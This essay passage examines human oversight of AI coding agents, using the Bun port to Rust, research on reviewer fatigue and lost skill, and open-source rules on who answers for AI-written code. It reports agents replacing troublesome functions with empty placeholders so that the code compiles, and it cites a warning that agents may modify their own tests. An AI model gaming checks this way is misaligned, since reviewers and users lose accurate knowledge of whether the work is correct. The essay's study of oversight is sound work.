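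Sumner spent most of the 11 days monitoring the agents' output, and when he found a recurring fault, he changed the instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. When he wanted every part of the program to compile, agents replaced troublesome functions with empty placeholders. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. He influenced the result through decisions like this one, each of which affected thousands of lines.

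The tests did much of the checking that someone reading the code would otherwise have done. Bun already had a suite with about a million assertions, each of which compares what the program does with what it should do. The suite was written in a different language from both the old and new versions, so it could test them equally well. Such tests can show that a program gives the right answer in the cases they cover, that an old fault has not returned, and that memory use stays within limits, but not that the code is easy to maintain or behaves well in other cases.

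Tests also cannot show that the developer asked for the right thing. This mattered little for Bun, because the old program defined correct behaviour for the new one. The shop has no earlier version of the discount to check the new code against. If the agent takes "over €50" to include €50 and writes a test on the same assumption, the code will pass. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) warns that agents decide for themselves what unclear instructions mean and may modify their own tests, so a person should at least read the tests.

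According to Sumner, Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June and "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026), a software developer, examined his own copy of Claude Code and found signs of the Rust version. Sumner has a stake in this account, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and he used an unreleased Anthropic model. A few quiet weeks are also weak evidence about rare crashes, which were part of the reason for the port.

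### The case that agents weaken their overseers

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the usual design of agents makes good oversight unlikely, and that oversight gets worse with long use. Users have to pursue their own goals while judging a fast stream of plans, commands and results. Frequent approval requests tire them, and seeing the agent's proposal first makes them more likely to agree with it. Over months, they get less practice at the work they are supposed to judge, as Bainbridge warned in 1983. If developers then train agents on users' approvals, they may reward output that is easy to approve rather than correct.

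The evidence is stronger for fatigue than for lost skill, and the training loop is a prediction. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a single session went on. For longer-term effects, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on studies of other kinds of work and on developers' own reports, though the fall in detection among Polish colonoscopists makes the concern about lost skill reasonable.

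Mitchell and colleagues propose measures for both the makers of agents and the organisations that use them. Makers could limit what an agent may do without approval, group related changes so that a person can judge them together, and ask users to record their own view before seeing the agent's. That last measure did not help the doctors who classified heart sounds, so a company should test it first. Employers could rotate staff, schedule regular work without AI and drop output targets that discourage scrutiny. They could also plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. The company in He's study would have learned far more from this than from its count of approvals. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse it to rate staff.

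### Whether anyone needs to read every line

An engineer could reply that reading code was never a very good way to find faults, and that automated tests, narrow permissions and reversible changes protect a software team better than a tired reviewer does. Many developers seem to want such protections. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers were about making agents bounded, observable or reversible. Mitchell and colleagues also include limits and automated checks among their supports, so the disagreement is mainly about what people must still do themselves.

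The engineer is right about a change like the Bun port, where independent tests defined success and the team could keep the old version. Requiring someone to read a million lines would have stopped the project or led to approval without real review. The argument is weaker for the shop. It can restore the old checkout code in a minute, but it can't easily recover money from customers it undercharged, and it can't take back a leaked password at all. A person should read the few lines that handle payments, private data or deletion, and the time saved by not reading the rest makes that easier.

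Reading the code also teaches people how the software works. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents improved students' performance on a first task but weakened their understanding of the code. According to *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, the advantage largely disappeared when the students later had to extend the program without the agent. Sumner dealt with this by keeping the new code close to the structure of the old, so that his team would still recognise it. A team that builds something new with agents lacks that familiarity. Its members could have the power to stop and override the agent, as Article 14 of the AI Act requires for high-risk systems, without knowing when to use it.

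### Who answers for merged code

The company in He's study labels pull requests that it attributes to AI. By April 2026 about 90 per cent of its pull requests had the label, so it no longer helped anyone pick out the changes that needed attention. The label also did not show whether anyone understood the changes.

Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, uses the term "unowned judgment" for cases where AI shapes a decision and no person or institution is prepared to answer for it. His main example is the review of scientific papers. One reviewer forms an opinion and uses AI to polish the wording, while another submits AI-written criticisms they could not defend. Both would answer "yes" if asked whether they had used AI, but only the first can explain the verdict. The question can also discourage honesty. Ye cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists hid their use of AI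 because colleagues might think them lazy.

Ye proposes instead that institutions choose which judgments need an owner, meaning someone who can explain the decision, respond to challenges and correct it if it is wrong. He does not discuss code, but the idea applies easily to it. The shop could require an owner for the discount rule and for any change to how it stores card details, without asking who typed each line. But a person can claim to own a judgment as easily as they can click "approve", so the shop would sometimes have to ask the owner to explain the decision.

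Open-source projects, which publish their code and accept changes from outsiders, have made different choices. Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024. The ban spares its volunteers from reviewing large amounts of poor code, but it depends on asking whether contributors used AI, the question Ye criticises, and they can answer falsely. The Linux kernel, the core of that system, allows AI assistance, but a person must review the code, sign off the contribution and take full responsibility for it. LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, requires contributors to read AI-written code before asking anyone else to, and expects them to be able to answer questions about it. This is close to Ye's test, because a maintainer can find out during review whether the contributor understands the change.

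These rules are fair to a volunteer, who decides what to submit and how long to take. An employee with a doubled review load has much less choice. GitHub, which hosts code for many companies, does not let the developer who assigned a task to its agent give the required approval for the result, so a second person has to review it. But if that person has forty other pull requests waiting, the rule may only add another silent approval. Late in He's study, the company began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review. The company cannot blame a reviewer for those changes, and responsibility should rest with the managers who decided which changes could skip human review.
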